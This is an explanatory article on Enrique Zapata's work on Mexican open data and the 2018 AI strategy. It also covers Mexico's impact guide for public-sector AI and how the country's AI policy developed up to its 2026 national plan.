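# Enrique Zapata on Mexico's AI strategy and public-sector AI in Latin America

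## Who is Enrique Zapata, and how did open data lead him to AI?

Enrique Zapata is a Mexican specialist in government data and artificial intelligence (AI). He ran open data policy in the Office of the President of Mexico under Enrique Peña Nieto, took part in the AI strategy that the Office announced in March 2018, and has worked since 2019 at CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Before CAF, he spent most of his career producing open data, which is data that a government publishes free of charge, in formats that computers can read, for anyone to reuse.

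### Career

Zapata studied international relations at the Universidad Iberoamericana in Mexico City and spent five years at Mexico's Ministry of Economy, working on trade negotiations with North America. In 2012 he entered the first class of Oxford's Master of Public Policy. He had planned to return to the ministry afterwards, he recalled in *Enrique Zapata*, a March 2018 profile from the Blavatnik School of Government. But in the summer of 2013 he met members of the new government's transition team, who were discussing a digital unit inside the President's Office, the first of its kind in Mexico. They asked him to join as soon as he finished the course.

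It became the National Digital Strategy office (Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional), and Zapata was one of several people who built its data work. An assessment of Mexico's readiness for open data, to which the World Bank contributed, lists Zapata, Ania Calderón and four others in a team under Alejandra Lagunes. The Skoll Foundation credits Calderón with leading the national open data policy for three years, including training programmes across more than 200 public institutions. By May 2017 Calderón had left to run the Open Data Charter, an international body that promotes common open data principles, and Zapata was General Director of Open Data.

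Biographies give two titles for the same job. The Five Islands AI Conference's *Enrique Zapata* has "Director General for Open Data", while the Open Government Partnership's *Enrique Zapata* has "Chief Data Officer". The 2016 *Open Government Data Review of Mexico*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), used "Chief Data Officer" as its English name for the open data directorate within the National Digital Strategy office.

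In 2018 Zapata became the first head of the National Digital Platform, the data system of Mexico's National Anticorruption System. He moved to CAF in May 2019, according to *Enrique Zapata*, a page on The Org, a site that compiles company organisation charts. The page lists his current title as Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence and GovTech (small technology firms that build products for public bodies). It also lists a doctorate in public administration and a master's degree in data science.

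### What the open data policy did

Mexico had rules on open data before Zapata arrived. *Datos abiertos en México* (Alpizar Vázquez, 2025) traces the first formal definition to a 2011 federal scheme and identifies a 2015 presidential decree as the turning point. The decree required government data to be free, machine-readable and accompanied by metadata describing each file's contents. It also created a single national catalogue and assigned responsibilities to each institution. Of Zapata's open data work, the decree is the part most clearly credited to him individually. Emma Truswell, who worked at the Open Data Institute, a London non-profit that advised Mexico, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Open data* that he drafted it and led it through government.

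An official guide then set out four steps for federal institutions: plan, publish, perfect and promote. Planning meant finding out what data an institution held and choosing what to open first. To help them choose, the government held a public consultation and listed priority datasets based on what each could contribute to national development goals. The national statistics office wrote technical norms so that files from different ministries would follow the same conventions. Institutions published through one portal, datos.gob.mx. The last step was to get people to use the data, so the government offered developers incentives to build applications for public bodies and mapped the companies and groups already working with its files.

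Much of the difficulty in opening up data came from officials' habits and worries. Truswell, writing about open data leaders in several countries, described civil servants who had spent decades learning to protect information and now had to give it away. Their colleagues and bosses worried about national security, privacy, data quality and embarrassing the administration. In Mexico, the Open Data Institute and Zapata's team set up "Data Squads", which spent intensive periods inside chosen ministries, teaching skills and trying to change attitudes.

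"At first, people didn't see how data was relevant to government," Zapata told the Blavatnik School in 2018. He argued that data mattered to government as a whole, saying "we proved that digital is part of the solution to many policymaking issues." The profile lists open contracting, the publication of data about what a government buys and from whom, among his successes, and the policy's most detailed record is in procurement.

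### Public procurement as a test

Mexico first had to find the records. The Government of Mexico's *ACWG- Open data proposal*, a set of slides for the G20's anti-corruption working group, reports a mapping of 400 datasets across the purchasing cycle. The records then needed a common format, so Mexico adapted the Open Contracting Data Standard. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Three cheers and three beers for Mexico’s open contracting leadership* (2016) explains that the standard covers a purchase from planning through tender, award and contract to implementation. With data for every stage, a reader can compare what a ministry planned to buy with what it advertised, see who won, and check what the supplier delivered. The Partnership, which promotes the standard, validated the Mexican version, OCDS-MX.

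Officials applied it to very large projects. The first data on Mexico City's new airport came out in March 2016, and a pilot followed for Red Compartida, a telecommunications network under a public-private partnership. Ordinary contracts were already public in bulk. Calderón, Montiel and colleagues, including Zapata, noted in *Entry for Procurement / Mexico* (2017) that the portal held all federal contracts since 2013 and updated the current year's file daily.

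They were disputing how the Global Open Data Index, an international ranking, had scored the licence on Mexico's procurement data. In a later post, Zapata and Oscar Montiel, of the organisation behind the index, were franker about the weaknesses. The same data appeared on several government sites, and the licence was unclear on some of them. Dataset titles used the wording of technical regulations, so ordinary users had trouble finding what they wanted. Some of the data belonged to local governments or other authorities, which the federal government could not compel to publish. The government agreed to rename datasets in everyday language where it could, and to add a section for non-technical users to the portal.

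### The anti-corruption trial

At the 2016 anti-corruption summit in London, Mexico promised to apply the Open Up Guide, an Open Data Charter handbook that lists 30 types of dataset useful against corruption. The guide is based on the idea that corruption works through networks, whose members leave traces in many separate government records. An investigator who combines a register of contracts with a register of officials' interests may see a pattern that neither shows alone.

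In 2017, the National Digital Strategy office and the Ministry of Public Administration ran the trial with the Charter, the anti-corruption group Transparencia Mexicana and another Mexican group, Cívica Digital, with money from the Inter-American Development Bank. They found 72 databases that matched the guide's 30 types, 60 of them held by the federal executive (Transparencia Mexicana, Open Data Charter and Cívica Digital, *Anticorrupción y datos abiertos*, 2018). The team checked each of those 60 against the Charter's principles, looked for empty fields and structural errors, checked whether the data followed any recognised standard, and sent the responsible agency specific recommendations.

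By February 2018, agencies had published seven new databases and made 32 others more open. Eight more were on their way, and agencies were still studying the advice for another six. Five contained reserved or confidential information. The remaining two became historical archives, which would no longer be updated, because the law governing them had changed. These were the directory of sanctioned public officials and a database tracking the status of public works contracts, both especially useful for investigating procurement fraud.

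The other 12 databases were outside the federal executive. Five covered political party financing, and the rest covered votes, court decisions, registers of lobbyists and campaign promises. The people running the trial could only recommend that the bodies in charge publish them.

Progress on 39 of 60 databases is a good result for the effort, but it doesn't measure how many corruption cases were found or prevented. The partners wrote that this first step did not guarantee that corrupt networks would be dismantled or that the work would continue. They were also partly assessing their own work, since the government reviewed its own data and the Open Data Charter its own handbook, and Zapata has sat on the Charter's advisory board. The Charter concluded in *Next steps* that the project had largely confirmed its approach, while showing some of the difficulties governments face in opening data.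 Mexico also made the guide an official standard in its open data policy, and the Charter says it was the first country to do so.

The National Digital Platform, which Zapata went on to head, applies a similar idea to the whole country by law. It is meant to connect six systems of records, including officials' declarations of assets and interests, lists of sanctioned officials and firms, and public contracts. According to the *Memoria documental* of SESNA, the anticorruption system's executive secretariat, the platform sends each search to the databases of the institutions that hold the information and displays the results in a single format, rather than copying the records into one store.

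This works only if those institutions connect. The system's coordinating committee issued operating rules in October 2018. It is unclear how much of them Zapata drafted, and he had moved to CAF by May 2019. About a year and a half later, the Open Contracting Partnership's *Increasing transparency and accountability* reported that an official barred from office in one state could still find a government job in another, and that only the federal government, the State of Mexico and Sonora were supplying their lists of barred officials and companies. In August 2024 the secretariat reported data for four of the six systems, still in pilot and development. Half of the state platforms lacked rules that matched the national ones on important points.

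### From open data to AI

By March 2018 Zapata's team was responsible for AI as well as open data. This was a small step, because the open data directorate already found, standardised and described datasets, and AI, as Alpizar Vázquez notes, generally needs structured, accessible data of good quality. For example, a program that searches for suspicious contracts will miss connections if two ministries write the same supplier's name differently, if award prices are blank, or if the list of sanctioned firms exists only as scanned pages. Many government uses of AI rely on medical, tax or welfare records that no ministry could publish, but inventories and standards are still useful for those records.

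Even good publication does not solve several problems. A register of sanctioned officials lists those the authorities caught, so it can miss others who were corrupt. In 2020 most of the National Digital Platform's data still came from the federal government, so a model trained on it could have treated missing state data as evidence of a clean record. Quiroz Plata (2026), in *Mexico's New Open Data Guidelines*, warns that anyone who combines "anonymised" files with other public sources may be able to identify the people in them. Quiroz Plata runs a cybersecurity company and has services to sell, but the five databases with reserved or confidential information in the 2017 trial suggest that the concern is practical. The OECD had also told Mexico in 2016 to simplify its privacy rules, because the many separate instruments confused both citizens and officials.

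Publishing data can also expose errors without correcting them, and Quiroz Plata notes that mistakes at the source grow in the products that companies build on the data. A citizen may learn from open data what information went into a model, but not how the model weighed it or which official is responsible for the result. Answering those questions requires rules about AI itself, which Mexico began to write in 2018.

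### The rankings and the policy's later course

Mexico ranked high on open data, but the evidence of the time doesn't support Zapata's claim in the Oxford profile that "we are global leaders in all data rankings." The OECD placed Mexico among its top five members on the 2017 OURdata Index, up from the top ten in 2014. The index scores governments on how available and accessible their data is and how well they support its reuse. The government's own G20 slides claimed fifth place on this index and first place on two others, but those first places were only within Latin America and the Caribbean.

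The OECD's longer reviews were also less favourable than its index. In 2016 the OECD found that Mexico was closely involved in international initiatives but was struggling to implement open data at home with greater effect on the economy and society. It recommended secure federal funding and a structured national strategy. Two years later, the OECD's *Open Government Data in Mexico* still identified room for improvement in governance, leadership, monitoring and digital skills.

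The worry about continuity proved justified. Alpizar Vázquez writes that priorities changed after a new federal administration took over in 2018, and that the policies that followed did not last. Limited capacity and weak follow-up hampered a federal policy for 2021–2024. A broader national policy, ConDATOS, followed in November 2023, led by the autonomous transparency institute, INAI. Institutions had only begun to carry it out when a March 2025 reform abolished INAI. Responsibility for open data passed to the new Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications.

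Mexico's standing fell over the same years, at least on the OECD's measure. It ranked 33rd of 38 countries on the 2023 OURdata Index. In the 2025 edition, it scored 0.25 against an average of 0.53. It scored zero on government support for data reuse, where the G20 slides had once ranked it second. Mexico did better in the 2025 Global Data Barometer, where Alpizar Vázquez reports that it placed fourth among 43 countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean.

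The OECD's latest figures stop at the end of 2024, before the government's newest attempt, the guidelines it issued in September 2025. The Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Lineamientos en materia de Datos Abiertos de la Administración Pública Federal* (2025) bind the whole federal administration. Each institution must put a senior official in charge of open data, write a publication plan that gives priority to data of high social value, and protect personal information. By April 2026, according to Quiroz Plata, the national platform held 5,690 datasets from 184 federal institutions. The guidelines are voluntary for the states, autonomous bodies and the other branches of government, so they still do not require publication of the records of party finance, court decisions and lobbying that the 2017 trial found outside the federal executive's control.

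## What was Mexico's 2018 AI strategy, and what was Zapata's part in it?

Mexico's 2018 AI strategy was a set of five actions that the Office of the President announced in March of that year. It is easy to confuse with two other documents. One is a policy report by the British consultancy Oxford Insights and C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on technology and social impact. The other is a guide to assessing AI systems that the federal government published in November 2018.

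| Document | Commissioned or issued by | Written by | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy report | The British government, jointly with Mexico's by one account | Oxford Insights and C Minds | Recommendations probably ready by March 2018, report out in June | Advice |
| 2018 strategy | Office of the President | Office of the President, with civil society and universities | March 2018 | Announcement of planned actions |
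| Impact analysis guide | National Digital Strategy office, AI subcommission, Ministry of Public Administration | The same three bodies | November 2018 | Self-regulation by federal agencies |

Several writers have mixed them up. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from a data governance project at George Washington University, presents the policy report as the national strategy. *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez, 2021), a comparison of six countries, lists two strategies for Mexico, the policy report and an agenda that a coalition published in 2020, but omits the March announcement. An advisory council to the IFT, then Mexico's telecommunications regulator, used the name "National AI Strategy" for what civil society, universities, companies and officials outlined in 2019.

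This mistake would lead anyone relying on DataGovHub to conclude that Mexico had committed to an AI office and a national research centre. Oxford Insights and C Minds had only recommended them in their report, "Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico".

### The policy report

Zapata and Constanza Gomez-Mont, the chief executive of C Minds, wrote an account of how these documents came about for Apolitical, a website for public servants. They wrote that the Mexican government decided in 2017 to start a national conversation about AI, and began by asking how ready the country was. They said it commissioned the study together with the British government, through Britain's Prosperity Fund. Cristina Martínez Pinto, who ran C Minds' AI for Good Lab, told Malta Business Weekly that the British Embassy in Mexico had commissioned it. Both versions can be true if the embassy handled the fund's money, but it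 is unclear how far Mexican officials set the questions.

Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the report summarised the views of more than 80 Mexican experts, but Martínez counted 68 interviews with people from government, industry, start-ups, universities and civil society. Some experts may have contributed without an interview.

Martínez dates the report to June 2018, three months after the strategy it was supposed to inform. Most likely, the government had the recommendations by March, and June is the date of the published version. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the recommendations were in place when the Office of the President launched the strategy. One of the strategy's actions was to open the report's medium- and long-term recommendations to public consultation, so officials must have known them by then.

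Oxford Insights and C Minds grouped their recommendations under five headings. On governance and public services, they proposed a steering group for AI and an Office for AI to help ministries carry out a national strategy. They saw uses for AI in health, education and social care, and in the government's internal work. For research and development, they wanted a national AI research centre, closer ties between universities and companies, new incentives, and a reform of intellectual property law. They also proposed a data sandbox through which researchers and companies could share data with each other.

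The skills proposals included teaching coding early in the school curriculum, creating more master's and doctoral programmes, and offering civil servants official training and certificates. Concern about jobs motivated these proposals. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that automation could affect 19% of Mexican jobs, or 9.8 million, within 15 years.

The proposals on data were closest to what Zapata's team already did. The government would maintain its open data infrastructure, create datasets that represented Mexico, and consider funding and curating data for priority sectors. INAI, the transparency institute, would revise the data protection rules. On ethics and regulation, Oxford Insights and C Minds suggested reviewing competition law to account for the value of data. They also proposed an AI ethics council to issue guidelines and award quality marks.

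### What the government announced, and what it did

The strategy was much smaller than the report. ivanvladimir cites it in slides on AI policy as a communiqué from the Presidency, "Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial MX 2018". Zapata and Gomez-Mont list its five actions without a budget, deadline or numerical target for any of them. The government also had little time left, as a new president took office on 1 December. Slides for a September conference, CADE Digital's *Estado digital, el momento de las grandes decisiones* (2018), put progress on the wider National Digital Strategy at 94%.

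The government did create the AI subcommission it had announced. The Office of the President was to lead it, with official places for industry, civil society, universities and some local governments. It was part of the existing federal Interagency Commission for the Development of Electronic Government, and by November it shared responsibility for the impact analysis guide. Of the five actions, creating the subcommission came closest to a specific proposal in the policy report, which was to set up a steering group. Martínez credited the report with the subcommission's creation.

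Another action was to find out how companies and ministries were using AI and what they needed. The Mexican Chamber of Telecommunication Industry was to document the uses in industry, while the government looked for good practice within its own institutions. Zapata and Gomez-Mont report no findings from either exercise, so it is unclear how far the work progressed.

The evidence on public consultation is mixed. Martínez described the policy report as a "living document" that anyone could edit online. But DataGovHub, which checked whether each country's government had consulted the public on its plan, concluded that Mexico's had not. The clearest example of public consultation came from outside government, in a national survey by IA2030Mx, a coalition formed in 2018 to work on AI policy. More than 1,500 people responded, with every state represented.

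Mexico had promised to support its leadership on AI in the OECD, the G20 and the D9, a group of governments with advanced digital services, but the achievements that Zapata and Gomez-Mont describe were in other forums. Mexico initiated a UN working group in which 34 countries took part. It also led the emerging technologies group of GEALC, a network for digital government in Latin America and the Caribbean. Zapata and Gomez-Mont do not say what either group produced.

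The remaining action was to continue the effort under the next government by working with everyone interested towards an official national AI policy. That aim implies that officials did not regard the March announcement as such a policy. The attempt failed at the federal level. The IFT's advisory council reviewed the key actions that the National Digital Strategy office had set out for planning the next digital strategy and found none on designing AI policy.

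The work the government completed needed little money. The subcommission fitted inside an existing commission, and officials could join or lead international groups as part of their ordinary work. The five actions did not include an AI office, a research centre or an ethics council, all of which would have needed staff and a budget.

### The founding of IA2030Mx

The coalition was meant to give people outside government a stake in the strategy, so that support for it would last. Accounts of how the coalition began differ. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government launched it with partners from industry, civil society and universities, and that it started with ten institutions. The OECD's *Mexican National AI Agenda*, an entry in its database of AI policies, describes it as a citizen coalition with nine founders. Martínez said that C Minds co-founded and co-led it.

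The counts may differ by one only because of who was considered a founder. It matters more whether the government or citizens launched the coalition, because a body that depended on the President's Office would have been less likely to survive a change of president. IA2030Mx did survive, and grew to more than 110 participants. From the end of 2019, six working groups under C Minds drew up recommendations for a national strategy. The 2020 agenda that García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez list as a Mexican strategy was therefore the coalition's work, and the five actions the government had published two years earlier did not amount to adopting it.

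### The impact analysis guide

The guide applied to AI systems in the federal administration. Its full title covers both principles and a method of assessment, which is probably why Zapata and Gomez-Mont count it as two documents. OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* lists five aims:

- monitor a system's impact, to make sure that it achieves the expected results;
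- explain to the people who deal with it how it reaches decisions, and what its benefits and risks are;
- protect privacy by building control and consent over data into the design;
- reduce the risk of discrimination from biased data;
- allow individuals to dispute the system's decisions.

Aguirre Sala (2022), in *Especificando la responsabilidad algorítmica*, describes the assessment as covering effects on human rights, equity and social welfare, transparency, and responsibility and obligations. The assessor examines five dimensions of the system: its use and management of data, the process involved, its autonomy and function, its socioeconomic reach, and its reach into government operations. Together these give an overall impact level of low, moderate, high or very high. Canada's assessment tool also combines several dimensions into one of four levels.

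In a hypothetical example, a ministry receives 100,000 applications a year for a cash benefit for poor families and wants to screen them with a model. The model scores each family using its income, size, schooling and earlier benefits, and rejects applications from those it rates as too well off. Officials see only the applications that pass.

The ministry would have to declare that the model uses personal data and decides whether a family gets money. The model has considerable autonomy because nobody reviews its refusals. It also affects people with few other resources and handles every application to a public programme, so a high or very high rating seems likely. Its autonomy would be lower if it only sorted the files and an official decided each case, but this would make little difference in practice if the official accepted nearly every score.

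Now suppose that 60,000 of the applicants are entitled to the benefit and the model wrongly refuses 3,000 of them. The ministry could say that it treats 95% of entitled families correctly, but to meet the aim on discrimination, it would have to break that figure down by group. If 12,000 of the entitled families live in the countryside and the model refuses 1,440 of them, the error rate there is 12%, compared with 3.25% for the other 48,000. Patchy records of rural incomes could produce such a gap. The ministry would find it only by rechecking a sample of refusals, because families refused by mistake never appear among the programme's beneficiaries.

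A refused family would need to know that a model had screened them, which facts counted against them and where to complain. Aguirre Sala quotes a European Commission warning that people affected by discrimination will probably not know that an AI system was involved, which makes it very difficult to complain. The right to dispute a decision therefore depends on both the explanation and an official with the power to overturn the result.

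Consent is harder to arrange. A family that needs the money can't realistically refuse access to its income data, so a consent box would protect it very little. Limits on what else the ministry could do with the data would be more useful.

The guide is weakest on what happens after a very high rating. The OECD classes it as self-regulation, and the OECD entry, last updated in September 2022, lists no evaluation. A ministry with a backlog of applications has a reason to judge its own model leniently. Aguirre Sala argues that impact assessments do not work without a way to hold someone accountable and a duty to act on the result. He proposes four responses for four levels of harm or risk: prevention, mitigation, repair and, for the worst cases, prohibition. He also wants some assessors to be independent of the people involved with the system.

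A voluntary guide was still defensible, because it gave agencies something to work with before Mexico had a law on AI, and in November 2018 the government had only weeks left to pass one. In January 2026, the federal science ministry (Secihti) and digital agency (ATDT) issued another statement of ethics and good practice, the *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026).

### Zapata's part

Zapata drafted the 2015 open data decree, but it is less clear who wrote the AI documents. His team was in charge of AI by March 2018, and the Open Government Partnership's biography describes him as responsible for developing AI policy. The Five Islands AI Conference credits him with designing and implementing data and AI initiatives in fields including disaster response and health. Speakers often supply such biographies themselves, so they are better evidence of his responsibilities than of who did the work.

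Zapata and Gomez-Mont (2020) also gave an account of the strategy in *Mexico*, a policy brief for CAF. The abstract calls them "the leaders of the initiative from government and civil society", though this description comes from the two of them and from Zapata's employer. Alejandra Lagunes, who coordinated the National Digital Strategy office, was more senior than Zapata, and the strategy was issued in the name of the Presidency.

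An OECD bibliography credits the policy report to Martinho-Truswell and colleagues, and credits Zapata, with Gomez-Mont, only for the 2020 brief. If the Mexican government did commission the report jointly, his team may have helped decide what it should cover.

Zapata and Gomez-Mont were writing about their own work. Gomez-Mont's organisation co-wrote the report, co-founded the coalition and chaired its working groups, while Zapata worked in the office that announced the strategy. Their account is good evidence of what the participants intended and the order of events, but their judgements of success need more caution. For example, they write that the actions made it possible to build "the legal bases" for governing AI in the public sector, but the OECD records the guide as self-regulation and says it was not a structural reform.

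Their claim that Mexico had Latin America's first AI strategy has better support. The earliest strategy that García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez list for another country is Colombia's, from 2019. But they make a more cautious claim themselves, that Mexico is considered the first country in the region to start work on a strategy.

Zapata's connection with the impact analysis guide is the least certain. The Open Government Partnership says he moved to the anticorruption platform in 2018 but gives no month, so he may have left the President's Office before the guide came out in November. He and Gomez-Mont credit the guide only to the government. He could have worked on it earlier that year, but neither his biographies nor the OECD's entry on the guide connects him with the drafting.

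## What lessons did Zapata draw from Mexico, and have they held up?

Zapata set out his lessons from Mexico about a year after he joined CAF, in a policy brief he wrote with Gomez-Mont. The bank published it on 4 June 2020, and their article for Apolitical makes similar points. They wrote both texts together, so it is impossible to separate his views from hers. Their main lesson was that a country needs its own AI policy and people outside government who will keep working on it when the government changes. Mexico's experience over the next six years is a fair test of that advice.

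### Whose model would Latin America follow?

Zapata and Gomez-Mont described three ways of governing AI. In parts of Asia, states controlled how organisations designed and deployed the technology. In North America, the private sector led and the state did very little. Europe was moving towards a mixed approach, in which the state enforced strong rules and large and small companies put them into practice. Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia had not settled on an approach. Countries in these regions that failed to choose one might have to follow someone else's model, with little or no say in how AI changed their governments and societies.

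Their picture of North America is out of date because the US government is now involved in model releases. Lawfare treated this involvement as de facto licensing in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026).

They also listed questions that made a national strategy necessary. What data will AI systems use, where will it come from, and what biases does it contain? How should companies such as Google and Facebook treat personal data within a country and across borders? How will each jurisdiction handle algorithmic accountability, meaning who must explain and answer for an automated decision? And how can a government protect human rights while benefiting from AI, whose economic potential they put at almost $16 trillion by 2030?

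These questions overlap. If a ministry buys a model from a foreign company, an official who wants to check it for bias may need records that the company keeps abroad and regards as trade secrets. Martínez-Del Campo, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and development in emerging economies*, note that Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada already limits algorithmic transparency. If the government ignored the agreement when writing its strategy, it could promise citizens explanations that officials had no power to obtain.

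The choice between leading and following is also less stark than Zapata and Gomez-Mont suggested. Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues report that US and Chinese corporations operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, so even a country with an excellent policy can depend on foreign suppliers. A country can also borrow foreign rules and keep control of its own law. A Brazilian bill that reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 would prohibit some AI systems, as the European Union's AI Act does, but Brazilian legislators can still amend it.

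### The five recommendations

Zapata and Gomez-Mont's first piece of advice to governments was to measure where they and the country's companies and universities stand, because nobody can draw up a sensible action plan without knowing that. Mexico had done so in the 2018 policy report, but such measurements soon go out of date. In June 2023 the National AI Alliance (ANIA) asked UNESCO to help with a new assessment. More than 250 people and organisations contributed, many of them through 18 round tables. UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) begins its recommendations with a map of the country's AI ecosystem, so Mexico was back at the first step six years after the policy report.

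International rankings are a rougher measure, and people often misread them. Oxford Insights, which co-wrote the policy report, also publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. Mexico ranked 22nd of 35 countries in the first edition, in 2017, which covered only OECD members, and 68th of 193 in 2023. A blog post from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, presented this change as a fall. UNESCO made a better comparison by following the same countries over time. All 13 that ranked below Mexico in 2017, including Chile, Poland and Portugal, had overtaken it by 2023. Mexico did lose ground, but much less than the drop of 46 places suggests.

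Mexico ranked 77th of 195 countries in the 2025 edition, a further drop of nine places since 2023. The number of countries had barely changed, but Oxford Insights scored them on different components, so the drop is weak evidence of decline.

Their second recommendation was to build partnerships across sectors so that companies, universities and ministries would not work against each other. They also wanted open channels for participation, to bring a wider range of views into the strategy. Mexico did best on this recommendation. IA2030Mx grew from ten institutions to more than 110, and according to UNESCO, over 400 people contributed to its 2020 national agenda. Five of the agenda's six themes resembled the headings of the policy report. The sixth was Mexicans abroad, a sensible addition because, according to Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues, Mexico has lost more AI specialists than it has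 attracted since 2019.

The agenda's effects are harder to judge. The OECD records that the coalition's board writes progress reports and that an evaluation exists, but the evaluation's results are not public. The OECD also lists the agenda's objectives as the same five that the Office of the President had announced as actions in March 2018. Either the coalition adopted them from the government or whoever filled in the OECD entry confused the two documents.

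Zapata and Gomez-Mont also wanted strategies to involve other branches and levels of government, to keep up momentum. The reasoning suits Mexico, where presidents are limited to a single six-year term. If Congress and the states have their own reasons to work on AI, a new president's lack of interest does less damage.

Congress did take up the subject. Senator Alejandra Lagunes, Zapata's former superior in the President's Office, was the leading figure in ANIA. Legislators in both chambers introduced several AI bills in 2023, on matters from health to sexual images made with AI. One would have created a Mexican Agency for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to propose a national strategy. In February 2025 the International Science Council (2025) noted that the proposal still had legislative stages to pass. UNESCO cites a 2022 finding that 20 of the 32 states had no digital policy,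 although some state governments had pushed ahead with local plans.

The fourth recommendation was to keep human rights and shared benefits at the centre of a strategy, so that AI would not widen existing social gaps. Zapata and Gomez-Mont did not say which institution should enforce this. UNESCO found that Mexican law already protected privacy and prohibited discrimination, but that without a national AI plan the country lacked the mechanisms to apply those principles to AI. Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues give facial recognition cameras and the identity system for football supporters as examples of this problem. INAI, the transparency institute, had pointed out serious gaps in data protection and accountability in these cases. UNESCO had counted INAI among the institutions that could help govern AI, but it no longer exists.

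Finally, they called public and private funding critical for a strategy meant to change a country over the long run. Mexico neglected this advice most. UNESCO found no item for AI in the federal budget, and reported that government spending on digital equipment fell from 0.69% of programmable expenditure in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023. The OECD puts the budget for the coalition's agenda at €120,000 a year. That would pay for meetings and a few staff, but not the research centre the policy report had recommended.

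### Was Mexico a blueprint?

Zapata and Gomez-Mont admitted that much of the government's digital work stopped after the 2018 election because the new administration had other priorities. They argued that this should not overshadow the progress, and offered Mexico as "a blueprint for other governments". At the time, they could point to a coalition that had outlasted the government that helped start it and was taking part in legislative initiatives.

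They were right that the network would last. The OECD names ANIA as one of the bodies responsible for carrying out the coalition's agenda, so the work passed from one group to the next. The alliance then drew up its own plan for the next presidential term, the *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*. Nobody has evaluated that plan, according to the OECD's database. In *ANIA Mexico Use Case*, a report for CAF, González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto (2024) credit an alliance programme with training more than 3,000 people and describe ANIA as a replicable model. Martínez Pinto came from C Minds, and CAF employs Zapata. Praise for the Mexican approach has thus come largely from people who helped build it or institutions close to them.

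The case against the blueprint is that none of this activity bound the government. The National Digital Strategy for 2021–2024 did not cover AI. UNESCO describes it as guidelines for austerity and for using the federal administration's computer equipment. No AI office survived from 2018, and in 2024 UNESCO found that Mexico had no AI strategy in force. UNESCO took its history of the earlier years from Zapata and Gomez-Mont's article, so it does not independently confirm their account of 2018. It based its 2024 finding on its own assessment, but it carried out that assessment with ANIA, which had an interest in showing that Mexico needed a strategy.

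Other governments could reasonably copy how Mexico built its coalition. They would also need money and an office with permanent staff, and even those might not be enough. INAI had both, plus constitutional autonomy, and Congress still abolished it. A broad coalition preserves knowledge and contacts under a hostile or indifferent government, but it can't make ministries act.

### The government returns to AI

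Federal interest revived under Claudia Sheinbaum, who became president in October 2024. Her government created the digital agency, ATDT, to move official procedures online and centralize the government's technical capacity. On 29 January 2026, the agency and the science ministry presented the Chapultepec Principles, ten statements on the ethical use of AI.

Several of the principles address questions that Zapata and Gomez-Mont had raised in 2020. Secihti and ATDT want every public decision that relies on AI to have people accountable for it and procedures for review and correction. People should be able to find out when an automated system supported a decision and, within reason, how it reached the result. If officials cannot explain a decision, they should not automate it. They should assess a system's social, territorial and environmental effects before and during its use.

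However, Secihti and ATDT's joint statement, *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas* (2026), describes the principles as a voluntary, non-binding guide. The principles are also less practical than the 2018 impact analysis guide, which gave agencies a way to rate a system's impact. A ministry that wants to follow the principle on assessing effects must find a method elsewhere.

In April 2026 the government also presented a National AI Plan, so Mexico now has a national strategy. Martínez-Del Campo and colleagues had identified the lack of one as among the country's main weaknesses, in an article accepted in November 2025 and published in March 2026. That finding is now out of date. They also criticised how digital policy stops and restarts with each six-year government. That criticism still stands, because the new plan will not be tested by a change of president until 2030.

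The plan has far more money behind it than the 2018 strategy did. Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reports funding of about 6 billion pesos for a supercomputer, Coatlicue, and $7 million to modernise a government data centre in Aguascalientes. A public training centre enrolled 10,000 students in its first intake. The government says it wants to avoid technological dependence on foreign corporations, which is close to Zapata and Gomez-Mont's warning about following a model made elsewhere. But the training centre relies on an alliance with 14 global technology companies, so the government is accepting some dependence in education while reducing it in computing.

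The size of the government's own technical team is uncertain. Aristegui Noticias reports that, under the plan, the agency's "AI factory" coordinates 100 experts, but Aguilar Alcántara (2026), in *Fábrica de Inteligencia Artificial de la ATDT desarrolla soluciones*, counted 20 specialists in October. The larger number may include people from other teams. According to Aristegui Noticias, the 100 experts completed six priority projects in their first year, including Ventanilla 24/7, which helps people find the right federal procedure by describing what they need in everyday language.

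Salazar (2026), in *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)*, considers the plan well structured and realistic about Mexico's existing infrastructure, but notes that it has no legal force or mechanism for implementation. He adds that the document had been available for months before the president decided to activate it in September. That is a reason for caution, since the next president could ignore it. José Reyez, in Hora Cero's *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026), argued that the plan came late and did not schedule everything it promised. He also called it Mexico's first national AI strategy, which suggests that the 2018 announcement had been largely forgotten.

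Carrying out the plan may be harder than writing it. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, compared Mexico with nine other middle-income and developing economies. El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026) reports that Mexico scored 35 out of 100 for policy capacity, the lowest of the ten, while Brazil scored 88 and India 96. The scores come from the 2025 readiness index, which predates the plan. Because policy capacity covers a government's vision and commitment, Mexico's score may improve in the next edition. Mexico came second of the ten on the International Monetary Fund's broader measure of how ready an economy is for AI. The two results suggest that the government has been a bigger obstacle than the economy.

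Mexico still has no general law on AI. Ruiz Ruiz (2026) proposed one in the Senate in February. Two months later, Aguilar Gil's *Con punto de acuerdo, para exhortar a la Junta de Coordinación Política* (2026) asked the Chamber of Deputies for a special commission to prepare one. In November, specialists were still complaining that efforts were scattered and that bills did not form a policy, according to Periódico Zócalo's *México se rezaga en inteligencia artificial por falta de coordinación* (2026).

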